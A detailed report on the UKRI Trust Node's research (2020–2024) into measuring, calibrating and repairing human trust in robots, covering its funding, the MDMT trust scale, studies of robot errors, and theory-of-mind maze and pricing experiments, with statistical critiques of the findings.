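# The UKRI Trust Node's research on measuring, calibrating and repairing human trust in robots

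## 2020–2021: the Trust Node's aims, its terms and its place in the UK programme

The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Trust (the Trust Node, or the Node) was a British research project on how people come to trust a robot, how researchers can measure that trust, and what a robot can do to regain it after a mistake. UKRI, short for UK Research and Innovation, is the country's main public funder of research. The project, named EN-TRUST (for "enhanced transparent interaction for trustworthy and safe autonomy"), ran from 1 November 2020 to 30 April 2024, according to the University of Manchester's *EN-TRUST* project record. Manchester was only one partner, but its dates match the three and a half years from November 2020 that the University of Bristol's *Multidisciplinary Bristol team receives £3m to investigate trustworthiness of future robots* gives for a sister project.

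Helen Hastie, a computer scientist at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, led the Node. The consortium had three other academics, according to Heriot-Watt's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* page. Thusha Rajendran is a developmental psychologist, also at Heriot-Watt. Yiannis Demiris of Imperial College London builds robots that help people move about and get dressed. Angelo Cangelosi of the University of Manchester works on robots that learn skills in stages, as children do.

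National Technology News' *Universities get £3m to bring trust to autonomous systems* puts the budget at £3 million, while Heriot-Watt gives a total award of £3.8 million. Both figures probably describe the same grant. British research councils normally pay 80% of a project's full cost, and 80% of £3.8 million is £3.04 million, which matches the "just over £3 million" per node reported in FutureScot's *Heriot-Watt’s National Robotarium to lead on developing the robots of the future*.

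The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme funded the Trust Node. UKRI launched this £33 million programme to study software and robots that make decisions with varying amounts of human control. Six research projects, called nodes, each studied one topic: functionality, governance and regulation, resilience, security, trust, or verifiability. A Hub at the universities of Southampton and Nottingham and King's College London coordinated them. FutureScot counted responsibility as a seventh node, but UKRI (2021) opened a separate £3 million call for that topic in February 2021. The call offered awards of £400,000 to £700,000, so several small projects shared roughly what a single node received.

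### Three pillars

At the launch, Hastie said the problem was that a person and a machine often lack a mutual understanding of the task and their surroundings. Her examples included self-driving cars, autonomous wheelchairs and "cobots", robots that work alongside people. In the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *ECR Staff to lead Research Nodes*, she said that systems would learn to recognise situations where trust is "typically lost unnecessarily" and would adapt that prediction to particular people and contexts. The University of Edinburgh's *Governance Node Seminar*, the abstract of a talk she gave to the programme's governance researchers, divides the plan into three "pillars of trust".

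One pillar was computational models of human trust, including theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or can see and to recognise that this may differ from one's own view. Rajendran illustrated this in May 2022 on the Living With AI Podcast's *The Psychology of Trust* with the example of someone who steps into a lift shivering. Onlookers immediately wonder whether the person forgot a coat. They infer a state of mind from behaviour, and a robot that worked with people would need some version of the same inference. Cangelosi's approach was to start by reading a person's intentions from gaze, movement and speech, then build on that to form a record of what the person prefers and wants. He doubted that a system could learn this properly from statistics over large amounts of data alone.

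Rajendran attributed the trust problem to a mismatch between what the person has in mind and what the robot represents. He also wanted the models to allow for differences between people. Some may have a higher baseline of trust than others, much as some are more extroverted. Psychologists call this trait propensity to trust. Researchers who ignore it can attribute an effect to a robot's design when it came from the mix of participants.

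The Node's second pillar was adapting these models when robots make errors or when conditions are outside anyone's control. In the July 2022 newspaper article *Why teaching robots and humans to trust each other is essential*, Hastie described a test case in which a robot unintentionally gives someone wrong directions in a maze. The robot then needs a way to gauge whether it has lost that person's trust and a way to rebuild it. Rajendran saw a gap in psychology here as well, since psychologists often ask whether someone trusts at a single moment and seldom track how trust develops, is lost and is repaired.

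The last pillar was testing with users, in realistic scenarios and across a range of sectors. Hastie pointed to a new Assisted Living Lab at the National Robotarium, the robotics centre that Heriot-Watt shares with the University of Edinburgh, and to the inspection of offshore energy equipment. Because of the pandemic, the team had to run some maze studies online, Rajendran said, with a robot character on a screen instead of a physical robot. This is a reasonable way to run a controlled experiment, but it is much less realistic than the testing the team had planned.

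The stated aims are also in tension. The launch material set the goal of increasing the adoption of autonomous systems, and Heriot-Watt's page refers to instilling trust in users. By 2022 Hastie was writing about an "appropriate" level of trust. If people follow a faulty robot more readily after it apologises, a team that wants more trust would count the apology as a success, but it may be a problem for a team that wants the right amount.

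### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

We need some definitions to tell those two readings apart. In the sense most useful for the Node's experiments, trust is a person's attitude that a robot will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Someone who is certain of the outcome or has nothing to lose doesn't need to trust the robot. Rajendran similarly said that experiments need some "jeopardy" and often have none.

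A robot is trustworthy if it deserves trust for a given task, whatever anyone thinks of it. A person can therefore distrust a trustworthy robot or trust an untrustworthy one. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do. Overtrust exceeds what the robot can do, and undertrust falls short of it. In one simulated fire, a clear case of overtrust, people ignored the emergency exit sign and followed an evacuation robot down a wrong turn, even though it had already performed badly. Undertrust is harder to spot because it usually means that people don't use a good robot at all.

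Comparing how often people follow a robot with how often it is right is not enough to measure calibration. Suppose a robot in a maze picks the correct turn 80% of the time, each junction has two ways to go, and the person has no other clue.

| How often the person follows | Share of correct turns |
|---|---|
| Always | 80% |
| At random, 80% of the time | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% |
| At random, half the time | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% |

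A person who follows the robot at a rate equal to its accuracy looks perfectly calibrated, but does 12 percentage points worse than someone who always follows it. Always following an imperfect robot is the best anyone can do in this maze, so a following rate of 100% does not prove overtrust. Following at random half the time is no better than tossing a coin, and here it probably reflects undertrust.

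If a robot's advice is right 80% of the time, and good advice saves a minute while bad advice wastes ten, following it loses a person an average of 1.2 minutes per junction (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2). A person who understood the robot perfectly would ignore it. More generally, such advice is worth taking only if an error loses less than four times what a correct turn gains. In a maze where errors waste little time at half the junctions and a lot at the other half, a sensible person and a confused one might both follow the robot exactly half the time.

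To show that either of them was miscalibrated, an experimenter would have to know what the person believed about the robot's accuracy, how serious a mistake would be, which advice the person took and what they could see for themselves. Rajendran's motto on the podcast was "behaviour is truth", by which he meant that what people do is better evidence than what they tell researchers. That is a fair warning about questionnaires, but researchers who measure behaviour still need to compare it with what a well-informed person would have done.

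### Ability and character

The maze example has so far covered only the robot's accuracy. The robot could also be dishonest if its owner had set it to send visitors the long way round, past advertisements. Visitors who found out would lose a different kind of trust, which a better map would not restore.

Researchers on trust in organisations had already addressed this in 1995, when Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed that people judge trustworthiness on three grounds: ability (skill at the matter in hand), benevolence (goodwill towards the person who trusts) and integrity (adherence to principles that this person accepts). Robot researchers commonly group these into two kinds of trust. Performance trust, which some papers call capacity trust, covers ability and is trust that a robot is reliable and capable. Moral trust covers integrity and benevolence and is trust that the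 robot is sincere and ethical. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), a 16-item questionnaire, scores the two separately.

The translation is loose. A highly able colleague can be unreliable, so performance trust covers more than ability did. Goodwill is mostly absorbed into "ethical" and "sincere", although a machine could be honest without doing anything for its user's benefit. It is also debatable whether sincerity means much when the speaker is a robot. One reason to ask about it anyway is that designers now have different jobs in mind for robots. Rezaei Khavas (2021), in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, attributes the field's growth to robots' shift from tools to teammates and partners. People expect more than accuracy from a teammate, and they may want different things from a robot that made an honest error and one that misled them, which matters for repairing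 trust.

### Trustworthiness in the wider programme

Most of the other nodes worked on the machine's side of the relationship. The Hub wanted both sides, and the University of Southampton describes its goal as systems "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice". Naiseh, Bentley and Ramchurn (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS)*, give the Hub's definition: a trustworthy autonomous system is one whose design, engineering and operation ensure that it generates positive outcomes and mitigates potentially harmful ones. They list seven things on which this can depend:

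- explainability, accountability and understandability to different kinds of user
- robustness in uncertain and changing environments
- assurance of design and operation through verification and validation
- the confidence that systems inspire as their functions evolve
- defences against attack
- governance and regulation
- attention to human values and ethics

The definition is broad and sets no threshold for how much harm a system may do, or to whom, before it stops being trustworthy. All but one of its items describe the system rather than the person trusting it. The exception is the confidence a system inspires, which is the person's attitude, and a plausible but bad system can inspire plenty of it. In a later paper from the programme, this item is confidence in a system's ability to adapt as required, which helps a little.

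A workshop called "Trust Me? I'm an Autonomous Machine" drew on the experience of people who build and study such systems. It was part of a one-year project funded by the Hub, which Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Trust Me? (I'm an Autonomous Machine)* dates from April 2021 to April 2022. McGarry (2021), in *Workshop Report*, counts 22 experts (the table of participants has 21 rows), most of them from universities and five from industry. They spent about three and a half hours online drawing "trust maps" of real systems, which showed the people involved and the connections between them.

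McGarry's main conclusion was that trust is a "distributed concern". One participant's company made a recommender system, software that suggests tradespeople or doctors based on what a user's friends think. The user has to trust both the friend's judgement and the software that chose which friend to show. The online marketplaces that build the software into their sites have to trust it too, and sellers depend on all of them. Another participant had worked with drones, many of which carry a camera only to avoid obstacles and delete each frame after use. People on the ground do not believe the frames are deleted. They distrust whoever operates the drone, so flying it safely may not change their minds.

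This is awkward for a project like the Node. An experiment with one person and one robot is useful because it isolates the relationship between them, so the experimenter can vary the robot's behaviour and hold everything else constant. But if much of the distrust in a hospital or on a street is directed at the manufacturer or the operator, changing the robot's gaze or having it apologise can address only part of it. The workshop does not establish how large that part is. It had few participants, most of them academics and none of them members of the public, and they discussed trust without anyone measuring it.

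They kept returning to risk. One called trust "the other side of the coin of risk", which fits the definition of trust as an attitude under uncertainty with something at stake. In the drone discussion, risk covered both whether the aircraft will do its job and how much damage it will do if it fails. A single rating of a robot's reliability does not separate the two.

### The roadmap paper

The clearest joint statement from the programme came out of another workshop, at its all-hands meeting in September 2021. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) starts from the premise that nobody can show a system is trustworthy without a specification, a written description of what the system is supposed to do. Engineers know how to specify a braking distance, but acceptable conduct near people is harder to specify. For example, the British Highway Code tells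 drivers who overtake to move back to the left as soon as they can without cutting in. Learner drivers pick up what this means from an instructor, but no machine-readable version of it exists.

Demiris is the only one of the Node's four investigators among the paper's fifteen authors. The acknowledgements include the Node's grant, EP/V026682/1, alongside those of other nodes. The first six of the paper's ten "intellectual challenges" follow the topics of the six nodes. Judging by the order of the list, the second corresponds to trust. It concerns robots that assist people at close quarters, for example with dressing or mobility. These robots need adjustable models of each person's skills, beliefs and intentions to decide when and how to help.

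The two main difficulties are that a robot has to infer these hidden states from sparse, noisy sensor data and that the person keeps changing. A child who uses a powered wheelchair becomes more skilled and needs less help, and a patient after surgery may improve slowly or relapse. The robot's model of the person then becomes outdated, whether suddenly, gradually or in cycles. This affects calibration because the right amount of trust changes too. A wheelchair that fitted its user well in spring may be less accurate at timing its interventions by autumn.

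On human trust itself, Abeywickrama and colleagues make several points in passing:

- An interactive robot should aim to calibrate people's trust to an appropriate level.
- A system has to be safe and also has to look safe to the person beside it.
- A fall in trust may call for changes to a system's behaviour even when its operation is perfectly safe.
- Technical reliability does not settle the matter, because people also consider who will answer for a failure.

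They add that "optimal safety does not imply optimal trust". Their example is an automated car in a market square where people wander across the road. The safest course is to wait until the way is clear, which may take all afternoon, while a car that creeps forward makes progress.

The paper sets out a sensible research agenda, but it reports no experiment and offers no way to measure trust or to tell when a robot has lost it. The challenge that matches the Node's topic is mostly about building good models of users, and it barely addresses whether those users trust the robot.

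### How the Node's work reached the programme

The roadmap is nevertheless the best-documented route by which the Node's people shaped the programme's thinking, since it carries an investigator's name and the grant number. Its second challenge cites four works, all by Demiris and co-authors and dating from between 2007 and 2020. The roadmap drew on an investigator's established expertise, when the Node was less than a year old and had few findings.

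The other direct channels are talks. Hastie presented the plan to the Governance Node, and Rajendran and Cangelosi appeared on the Hub's podcast. Rajendran used the podcast to describe a "gold standard" set of questions on propensity to trust, which the Node was developing for the Hub and for wider use. In his view, computer scientists too often make up trust questionnaires or take them off the shelf without checking that they are valid and stable over time. The questions would have been a concrete contribution to other people's research, but the podcast is evidence only of what the Node intended, not that other nodes adopted them.

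Within about a year, three groups in the programme raised the question of whether a machine can or should trust a person. The workshop participants asked whether autonomous systems can trust us. According to the roadmap, a system's trust in its human partner is as important as the partner's trust in the system. Rajendran told the podcast that Cangelosi had found situations in which a machine should not trust a person, particularly a deceiver. This similarity is weak evidence of the Node's influence, because nothing shows that any of the groups took the question from the Node, and it is obvious enough to have occurred to them separately. The "Trust Me?" project had no Node investigator on its team, and its report keeps the participants anonymous.

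The programme's largest scientific gathering, the First International Symposium on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, met on 11 and 12 July 2023 at Heriot-Watt, where the Node was based. Horizon CDT's *Student paper accepted to TAS’23* (2023) announced 18 full papers and 33 posters. According to the TAS Functionality Node's *TAS community gathers for our first International Symposium*, the pandemic had until then kept the Hub and the nodes from bringing the community together, so the event gave researchers a rare chance to compare results in person. Hosting it is not evidence of the Node's influence, however. The day before the symposium opened, the four responsibility projects met in Edinburgh and worked on a joint declaration, Responsible AI UK's *Edinburgh declaration on responsibility for responsible AI*, in which the Node had no visible part.

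At the closing showcase in London in March 2024, Marta Romeo spoke on regulating social robots and took part in a session on healthcare. She had been a postdoctoral researcher in the Node at Manchester and had since moved to Heriot-Watt. One exhibition booth showed smart wheelchairs for people with disabilities, a kind of machine Demiris had published on in 2015. The brochure, UKRI TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), does not label Romeo's contributions or the booth as the Node's work, so the same caution applies to them.

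## 2021–2022: measuring trust when a robot makes errors

To show that a robot's mistake reduced someone's trust in it, researchers have to measure that trust before and after the mistake. They can ask people, usually with a questionnaire, or observe their behaviour. Asking is easy, and it can separate trust in a robot's skill from trust in its honesty. But people usually answer after the event, when they may have revised their memory of it to fit how things turned out. Behaviour is less open to such revision but harder to interpret, because people follow advice for many reasons besides trust.

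### How the MDMT works

Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle began developing the MDMT in 2017, when Ullman was a doctoral student at Brown University. Malle and Ullman (2023) describe in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* how they started with 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled" and "honest". They asked people to place each one on a scale from trust that an agent can complete a task to trust that it will not put them at risk. They expected the words to form two groups, but the answers fitted four groups better: reliable, capable, ethical and sincere.

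The version that Ullman and Malle (2019, *MDMT*) released for other researchers has four items in each group. The table's last column gives Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as people's answers to the items in a subscale agree more closely.

| Total | Subscale | Items | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | Reliable | reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent | 0.92 |
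| Performance trust | Capable | capable, skilled, competent, meticulous | 0.92 |
| Moral trust | Ethical | ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity | 0.81 |
| Moral trust | Sincere | sincere, genuine, candid, authentic | 0.79 |

People rate the robot on each item from 0 (not at all) to 7 (very). Each subscale score is the average of four ratings, and each total score is the average of eight ratings.

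Every item also has a "Does Not Fit" option, for people who think a word like "principled" can't describe a robot such as a vacuum cleaner. Researchers treat this answer as a missing value, which spares people from giving a meaningless number but can distort the scores. Someone who rates a robot 6 for "ethical" and ticks "Does Not Fit" for the other seven moral items gets a moral trust score of 6, based on one word. If the same person decides after an error that "sincere" does fit, and rates it 2, the score drops to 4 although their opinion of the robot's ethics has not changed. Malle and Ullman report that people choose "Does Not Fit" more often for simpler robots, especially on the moral items. Anyone comparing a plain robot with a humanlike one should therefore check how many ratings each score is based on.

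A later, 20-item version adds a fifth subscale for benevolence, which covers some of the goodwill that the older version left out. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists the subscale's items as "benevolent", "kind", "considerate" and "has goodwill".

### What people do, and why they do it

The most common behavioural measure is compliance, or how often people do what a robot suggests. *Common (good) practices measuring trust in HRI* (Holthaus and Rossi, 2023) also mentions recording whether people tell a robot a secret. Both come close to measuring trust itself, because the person takes a risk instead of reporting an attitude. Researchers can also collect both measures throughout an interaction without stopping it.

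Compliance is an imperfect measure of trust because people also comply for other reasons. *On the Impact of Different Types of Errors on Trust*, by Flook, Shrinah and colleagues, describes a 2015 experiment by Maha Salem and colleagues in which a home robot asked visitors to water a plant with orange juice, throw away letters and log in to someone's laptop. The visitors did as it asked. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, by Gul, Turner and Fuentes (2025), cites this experiment as a warning, because participants obeyed partly out of enthusiasm for taking part in research and regarded the robot as an extension of the researchers.

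Questionnaires have the same weakness. Flook and colleagues ask whether people who rate a robot are really rating the researcher who programmed it. If so, a questionnaire and a behavioural measure can give matching results even though neither accurately measures trust in the robot.

Accurate measures of trust and reliance can still disagree. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues note in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’* that trust may not perfectly predict whether people rely on a technology. A busy nurse might use a robot she distrusts because nobody else is available to help.

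### Errors in a Covid-19 triage

Nesset, Robb and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in HRI*, examined how trust in a robot changed when it made errors, and whether this depended on how transparent the interaction was. The robot triaged patients arriving at a hospital with suspected Covid-19, sorting them by urgency, a task where misplaced trust could do harm.

Errors affected trust, as in earlier studies, but the effect depended on the level of transparency. High transparency also led participants to make better-informed decisions about their health. The health decisions are the more useful result for calibration. A transparent robot might lose less trust after an error because people understand what went wrong, or more because they notice it, and either response could be appropriate. Better decisions are an improvement in either case, but they don't prove that people's trust matched the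 robot's abilities more closely, since transparency may simply have given them more information.

The study was probably groundwork for the Node rather than a product of it. It appeared in March 2021, only four months after the Node began, and the University of Edinburgh's record of *Transparency in HRI* links the study to the ORCA Hub, an earlier project on robots for offshore energy.

A year later, *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* (Nesset, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) compared three measures of trust in a Covid-19 triage scenario. The MDMT, another validated questionnaire and a single question were equally sensitive to changes in trust. The researchers concluded that one question gives similar results to the longer questionnaires when there is a distinct break in trust. This would help with studies outside the laboratory, where few passers-by will stop to answer 16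 questions.

Hastie and Rajendran, two of the Node's investigators, co-wrote the paper. The comparison is the first of five studies in Birthe Nesset's doctoral thesis, *Building and breaking trust* (2025), which they supervised with Marta Romeo. Nesset used it to choose measures for the rest of the thesis.

### The limits of a single question

It is difficult to prove that two measures are equally sensitive. When researchers find no significant difference between them, they may have had too few participants to detect one. To show that the measures are equivalent, researchers have to decide in advance how big a difference would matter, then show that the true difference is very probably smaller.

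Suppose trust falls by 2 points on a questionnaire and by 1.7 on a single question, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two falls runs from −0.4 to 1.0. The difference is not significant, but the data are compatible with the single question missing half of the 2-point fall.

There is also a statistical reason to expect a single question to be less precise, since averaging several answers cancels out some of the noise in each. If all the items in a subscale are equally good, the reliability *r* of one item follows from alpha (α) and the number of items (*k*):

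*r* = α / (*k* − (*k* − 1)α)

A single item has a reliability of 0.74 on the reliable subscale (alpha 0.92) but only 0.48 on the sincere subscale (alpha 0.79). An experimenter who used one item instead of four would need about 24% more participants to detect the same change in the reliable score, and 63% more for the sincere score. These figures are only a rough guide to how a general question about trust would perform, since it is not one of these items. They do suggest why a single question is best suited to detecting a distinct break in trust, because a large enough fall shows up even on a noisy measure.

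A single trust rating also cannot separate performance trust from moral trust, and adding participants won't fix this. A triage robot that misreads a thermometer and one that lies about the reading might both lower a participant's rating from 6 to 3.

The MDMT's extra length is therefore worthwhile if its subscales respond to different events. Ullman and Malle tested this in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, recruiting 798 people online and analysing the answers of 759. Each participant read about a robot in one of four jobs, such as an airport security officer selecting travellers for pat-downs, and rated it on all 16 items. They then read that its behaviour had changed for better or worse, and rated it again. In one version, the robot went from completing its task 7 times out of 10 to only 4. In another, it began to disregard the airport's procedures.

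Scores on all four subscales changed when the behaviour improved or worsened. The direction of the change accounted for 43% of the variation in the reliable scores and 39% in the capable scores, but only 17% in each of the two moral subscales, ethical and sincere. The subscales also responded to evidence meant for other subscales. Reliable and capable scores moved together, as did ethical and sincere scores, partly because the changes meant to show capability or sincerity had little effect on any of the scores. A principal components analysis, which looks for groups of items that vary together, found two groups. The experiment supports the MDMT's two totals better than its four subscales, and Ullman and Malle acknowledged that even the totals behaved rather alike.

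Malle and Ullman describe slightly stronger evidence from a later experiment in Ullman's thesis, in which information about a robot's or a person's kindness changed the benevolence score more than the other scores. They still accept, citing the Heriot-Watt comparison, that one question may be enough to measure a general feeling of trust. For repeated measurements, they suggest a 10-item short form that keeps the subscales.

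*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) raises a different objection, that the MDMT may not work reliably when people meet a robot, because Ullman and Malle validated it on written descriptions. A small laboratory experiment with a physical robot, *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), gives some reassurance. After the robot violated participants' trust, their moral trust fell significantly (p = 0.003) but their performance trust did not (p = 0.07), a pattern that a single question about trust would have hidden. But technical problems had cut the sample from 24 people to 14, so the p-value of 0.07 is poor evidence that performance trust held steady.

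One question is probably enough to detect that trust has broken. The two MDMT totals are better for research on repair, because researchers need to know what kind of trust broke.

### The task and the stakes

Results also depend on the robot's task. *Putting Robots in Context* (Romeo, Torre and colleagues, 2023) reports two online video studies of whether a robot's voice and empathic behaviour affect trust. Cangelosi, the Node's Manchester investigator, was a co-author. The robot expressed either affective empathy (sharing a feeling) or cognitive empathy (understanding it). According to the paper's supplementary materials (2023), participants in one study watched three short extracts, and those in the other watched a robot help someone navigate a corn maze.

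Neither voice nor empathy affected trust in the general context, but voice did affect it in the specific task. Romeo and colleagues concluded that context determines whether such features matter. This fits Malle and Ullman's view that "Do you feel you can trust X?" is often too vague, and that researchers should ask whether people trust X to do Y. But the evidence is not conclusive, because the two studies used different videos, and finding an effect in only one doesn't show that the effects differ.

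*We are all Individuals* (2023), a study of a robot barista, also found that voice was the main influence on trust in a specific task. Questionnaire items about distrust and danger did not distinguish its introverted robot from its extroverted one. Both robots had done their jobs properly and given nobody a reason to worry, so these items were not useful in this experiment, though they may still be valid in general.

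Flook and colleagues had already asked whether people have enough at stake in laboratory tasks for researchers to measure trust. Their two experiments, with 160 participants in total, predate the Node, and the paper lists a different research grant as its funding. In one experiment, the robot TIAGo guided 100 people through building a large plastic toy, which took a little over five minutes on average. It knocked parts off the table with some participants, and gave others a wrong instruction that later left them stuck. The robot acknowledged its error to some of these participants, while the experimenter stepped in for the rest.

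People who saw an error gave lower trust ratings (p = 0.03). A randomly chosen person from the error-free group would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other groups about 63% of the time, against 50% if errors made no difference. That is a moderate effect, but errors did not significantly change answers to any of four questions about working with the robot again. With five outcomes tested, a single p-value of 0.03 could easily be luck. Neither the type of error nor whether the robot acknowledged it made a significant difference.

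The other experiment measured how close 60 people would get to Pepper, a humanoid robot. Some had just seen it knock over a pile of objects, some had seen it mistake the experimenter's gender, and others had seen no error. People walked closer to the robot after it had knocked things over than when it had made no error. But when the robot approached them, they stopped it farther away, and the gap between the two distances differed significantly from the gap in the error-free group. People may have been curious about a clumsy robot when they controlled the distance, and warier when the robot did. Distance alone is a poor measure of trust if the same error can shorten or lengthen it depending on who is moving.

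Flook and colleagues suggest that the low stakes may explain their weak results. A mistake in assembling a toy was only annoying, and volunteers excited by robots may forgive a lot. That is plausible, but the small samples could also explain the results. With 33 people for each type of error in the toy experiment, a difference of half a standard deviation would reach significance only about half the time, and with 20 per group in the Pepper experiment, only about a third of the time. The paper therefore gives little reason to think that all errors affect trust equally.

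Its objection still applies to research like the Node's. A simulated hospital triage raises the imagined stakes, but taking bad advice doesn't harm a participant's health. Researchers could safely raise the real stakes by paying participants according to how well they decide, although earning a few pounds less is still much less serious than missing an infection.

### Choosing a measure since 2024

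Recent reviews show that researchers have not settled on a standard measure of trust. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (De Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 articles, of which 27 fell into a category of trust measurement. Nine of the 27 used questions written for that study, eight combined several measures and seven used a validated scale. Ten of the 34 did not define trust. When two studies measure different things, it is hard to tell whether their findings about robots conflict.

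A validated scale does not guarantee a good measurement either. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), on a popular questionnaire about automation, warns that altering parts of a scale can easily invalidate it. Yet some adaptation is hard to avoid. For *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), researchers reworded questionnaire items to suit tasks in which people talked with a robot. They interpreted the answers alongside behaviour because questionnaires may miss moment-to-moment changes in trust.

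HRI Scale Database's *Multdimensional Measure of Trust* (2024), an expert assessment of the MDMT's newer, 20-item version, found that it met 3 of 13 criteria (23%). The score mainly reflects what the scale's developers had published, since much of the detail is in Ullman's thesis. It justifies asking for better documentation but does not show that the scale fails.

Most of the advice favours combining methods. Gul and colleagues reviewed studies of older adults and assistive robots published between 2013 and 2024, and found that most took place in laboratories and relied on what people reported. They propose combining subjective and objective measures, and testing robots in people's homes. Holthaus and Rossi had already called a mix of methods the field's "gold standard", but they also wanted researchers to ask people directly whether they trust a robot, and why, which supports using a single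 question alongside the longer scales.

*Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends considering the context and how humanlike the system is when choosing a measure. On that advice, performance items might be enough for a warehouse robot, while a robot that talks to patients would need the moral items too. When time is short, researchers could use the three-item version of the 12-item trust scale introduced in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. Three items should be less noisy than one but are too few to give reliable separate scores for performance and moral trust.

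## 2022–2025: does a robot that models its partner's mind earn the right amount of trust?

Someone who asks a stranger for directions usually considers whether the stranger knows the area and has any reason to mislead them. Both judgements depend on theory of mind, which children develop gradually. *Would a robot trust you?* (Vinanzi, Patacchiola et al., 2019) describes an experiment by Kimberly Vanderbilt and colleagues with 90 children aged three to five. Each child watched a video of an adult giving good or bad advice to someone who was looking for a sticker in one of two boxes. The same adult then advised the child. Only the five-year-olds could tell helpful adults from deceptive ones.

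The Node's researchers wanted to know whether this link between theory of mind and trust extends to robots. If a robot shows that it understands what a person knows and wants, the person has more information for deciding whether to rely on it. But this behaviour could also make the robot seem cleverer than it is.

### False beliefs and prices

Cangelosi's group at Manchester had already tried a simple version of the idea. In *When Would You Trust a Robot?* (2021), Mou, Ruocco and colleagues showed each of 32 students and staff one of two videos. In both, a woman, Anne, hid a cube under a green cup and left the room, and a man, Sam, moved it under a blue cup. Sam then asked the humanoid robot Pepper where Anne would look. Psychologists use this puzzle, the Sally-Anne test, to check whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs. Pepper gave the right answer (the green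 cup) in one video and the wrong one in the other.

Each participant then played a pricing game with Pepper. The robot offered two prices for each of 16 household objects, and the participant picked one. On eight of the objects, Pepper disagreed and asked whether they wanted to change. Among the 29 people whose data the researchers kept, those who had seen Pepper pass the test switched 45% of the time and the others 31%, a difference of about one switch per person.

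The paper gives p = 0.047 for this difference, but its test statistic (t = 1.73 with 27 degrees of freedom) yields that value only in a one-tailed test, which ignores any effect in the opposite direction. The researchers chose their sample size assuming a two-tailed test, which gives p = 0.095. The two groups' scores on a trust questionnaire were almost identical.

Even if the effect is real, it isn't clearly a good one. Pepper disagreed about the same eight objects whichever price people chose, so its disagreement was no evidence about the correct price. Being able to predict where Anne will look for a cube also doesn't show that a robot can price a gas refill. Participants couldn't have known that the disagreements were scripted, but the result suggests that a robot's social skill can lead people to give more weight to its advice on an unrelated subject.

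In *Theory of mind improves human's trust in an iterative human-robot game* (Ruocco, Mou and colleagues, 2021), people watched a robot take the Sally-Anne test and then decided over several rounds how many coins to invest in it. *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025) reports that they invested more on average in the robot with the better theory of mind, although trust did not differ significantly over the rounds. An investor needs a partner who is fair as well as clever, because one who reads minds well might also be better at cheating. This game therefore comes closer to testing moral trust than a task about prices does.

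The US Air Force's research office funded the pricing study, and a partnership between the defence company Thales and the University of Bristol separately supported one of its authors. The study does not credit the Node.

### A maze with three personas

*Exploring Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Romeo, McKenna and colleagues, 2022) reports the Node's main experiment on this question. Three of the Node's four investigators, Hastie, Rajendran and Cangelosi, were co-authors, and the paper was a finalist for the best paper award at a robotics conference in Naples. Participants worked with a robot online to get through a maze. The robot had one of three personas: one was neutral, one explained its reasoning in technical terms, and one mimicked theory of mind.

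The technical persona is a useful control. With only the other two personas, the researchers could not have told whether any benefit came from taking the listener's point of view into account or from giving an explanation at all.

Romeo and colleagues concluded that the robot's theory of mind influenced people's decisions and made their trust more appropriate to the robot's competence. This is a stronger claim than that it raised trust. Suppose people in the earlier maze example, where the robot is right 80% of the time, also have some clues of their own. The figures below are invented to show the difference.

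| Person | Follows correct advice | Follows wrong advice | Correct turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 70% | 62% |
| Trusts the robot more | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| Trusts it more selectively | 90% | 40% | 84% |

People score better if they simply trust the robot more, so a faster route through the maze would not show that they had become better at judging when to trust it. The researchers would need to look separately at what people did when the advice was wrong, or show that people had trusted the robot too little to begin with.

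*Can You Handle The Truth?* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) summarises the maze result as people perceiving the robot with theory of mind as more reliable. On its own, that is evidence that people trusted the robot more, but not that their trust was better calibrated. If all three personas gave equally good directions, people should have relied on each equally, and a higher rating for one was an improvement only if people were too sceptical of the others.

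The robot also had no theory of mind of its own. Hellou and colleagues note that the experiment used the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a person secretly controls some or all of what a robot does. This is a sensible way to test an ability before anyone builds it, but participants who trusted the robot because it seemed to understand them were trusting an ability it lacked. The safest reading is that how a robot talks about its partner's perspective can change what the partner decides. The claim about calibration is plausible, but supporting it requires the separate comparison of good and bad advice.

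### Two views of the same maze

The next version used a physical robot and reversed the problem, so that the person had to take the robot's point of view. *Theory of Mind and Trust in Human-Robot Navigation* (McKenna, Romeo and colleagues, including Hastie and Demiris, 2023), presented at the programme's 2023 symposium, proposed combining a navigation task with the Director Task, a psychological test of perspective taking. In the usual version, a "director" who can't see everything on a set of shelves asks participants to move objects, and they have to work out which object the director means. The plan also included the complexity of the maze as a possible influence on trust.

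*The Role of Visual Perspective Taking in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) demonstrates the task on video with Vector, a palm-sized robot. Participants see the maze from above, while Vector sees only what is in front of it. When Vector drives towards the bottom of the participant's view, its left is the participant's right. At each junction it announces the options, listens to the participant's choice, suggests a route and then asks for a final decision.

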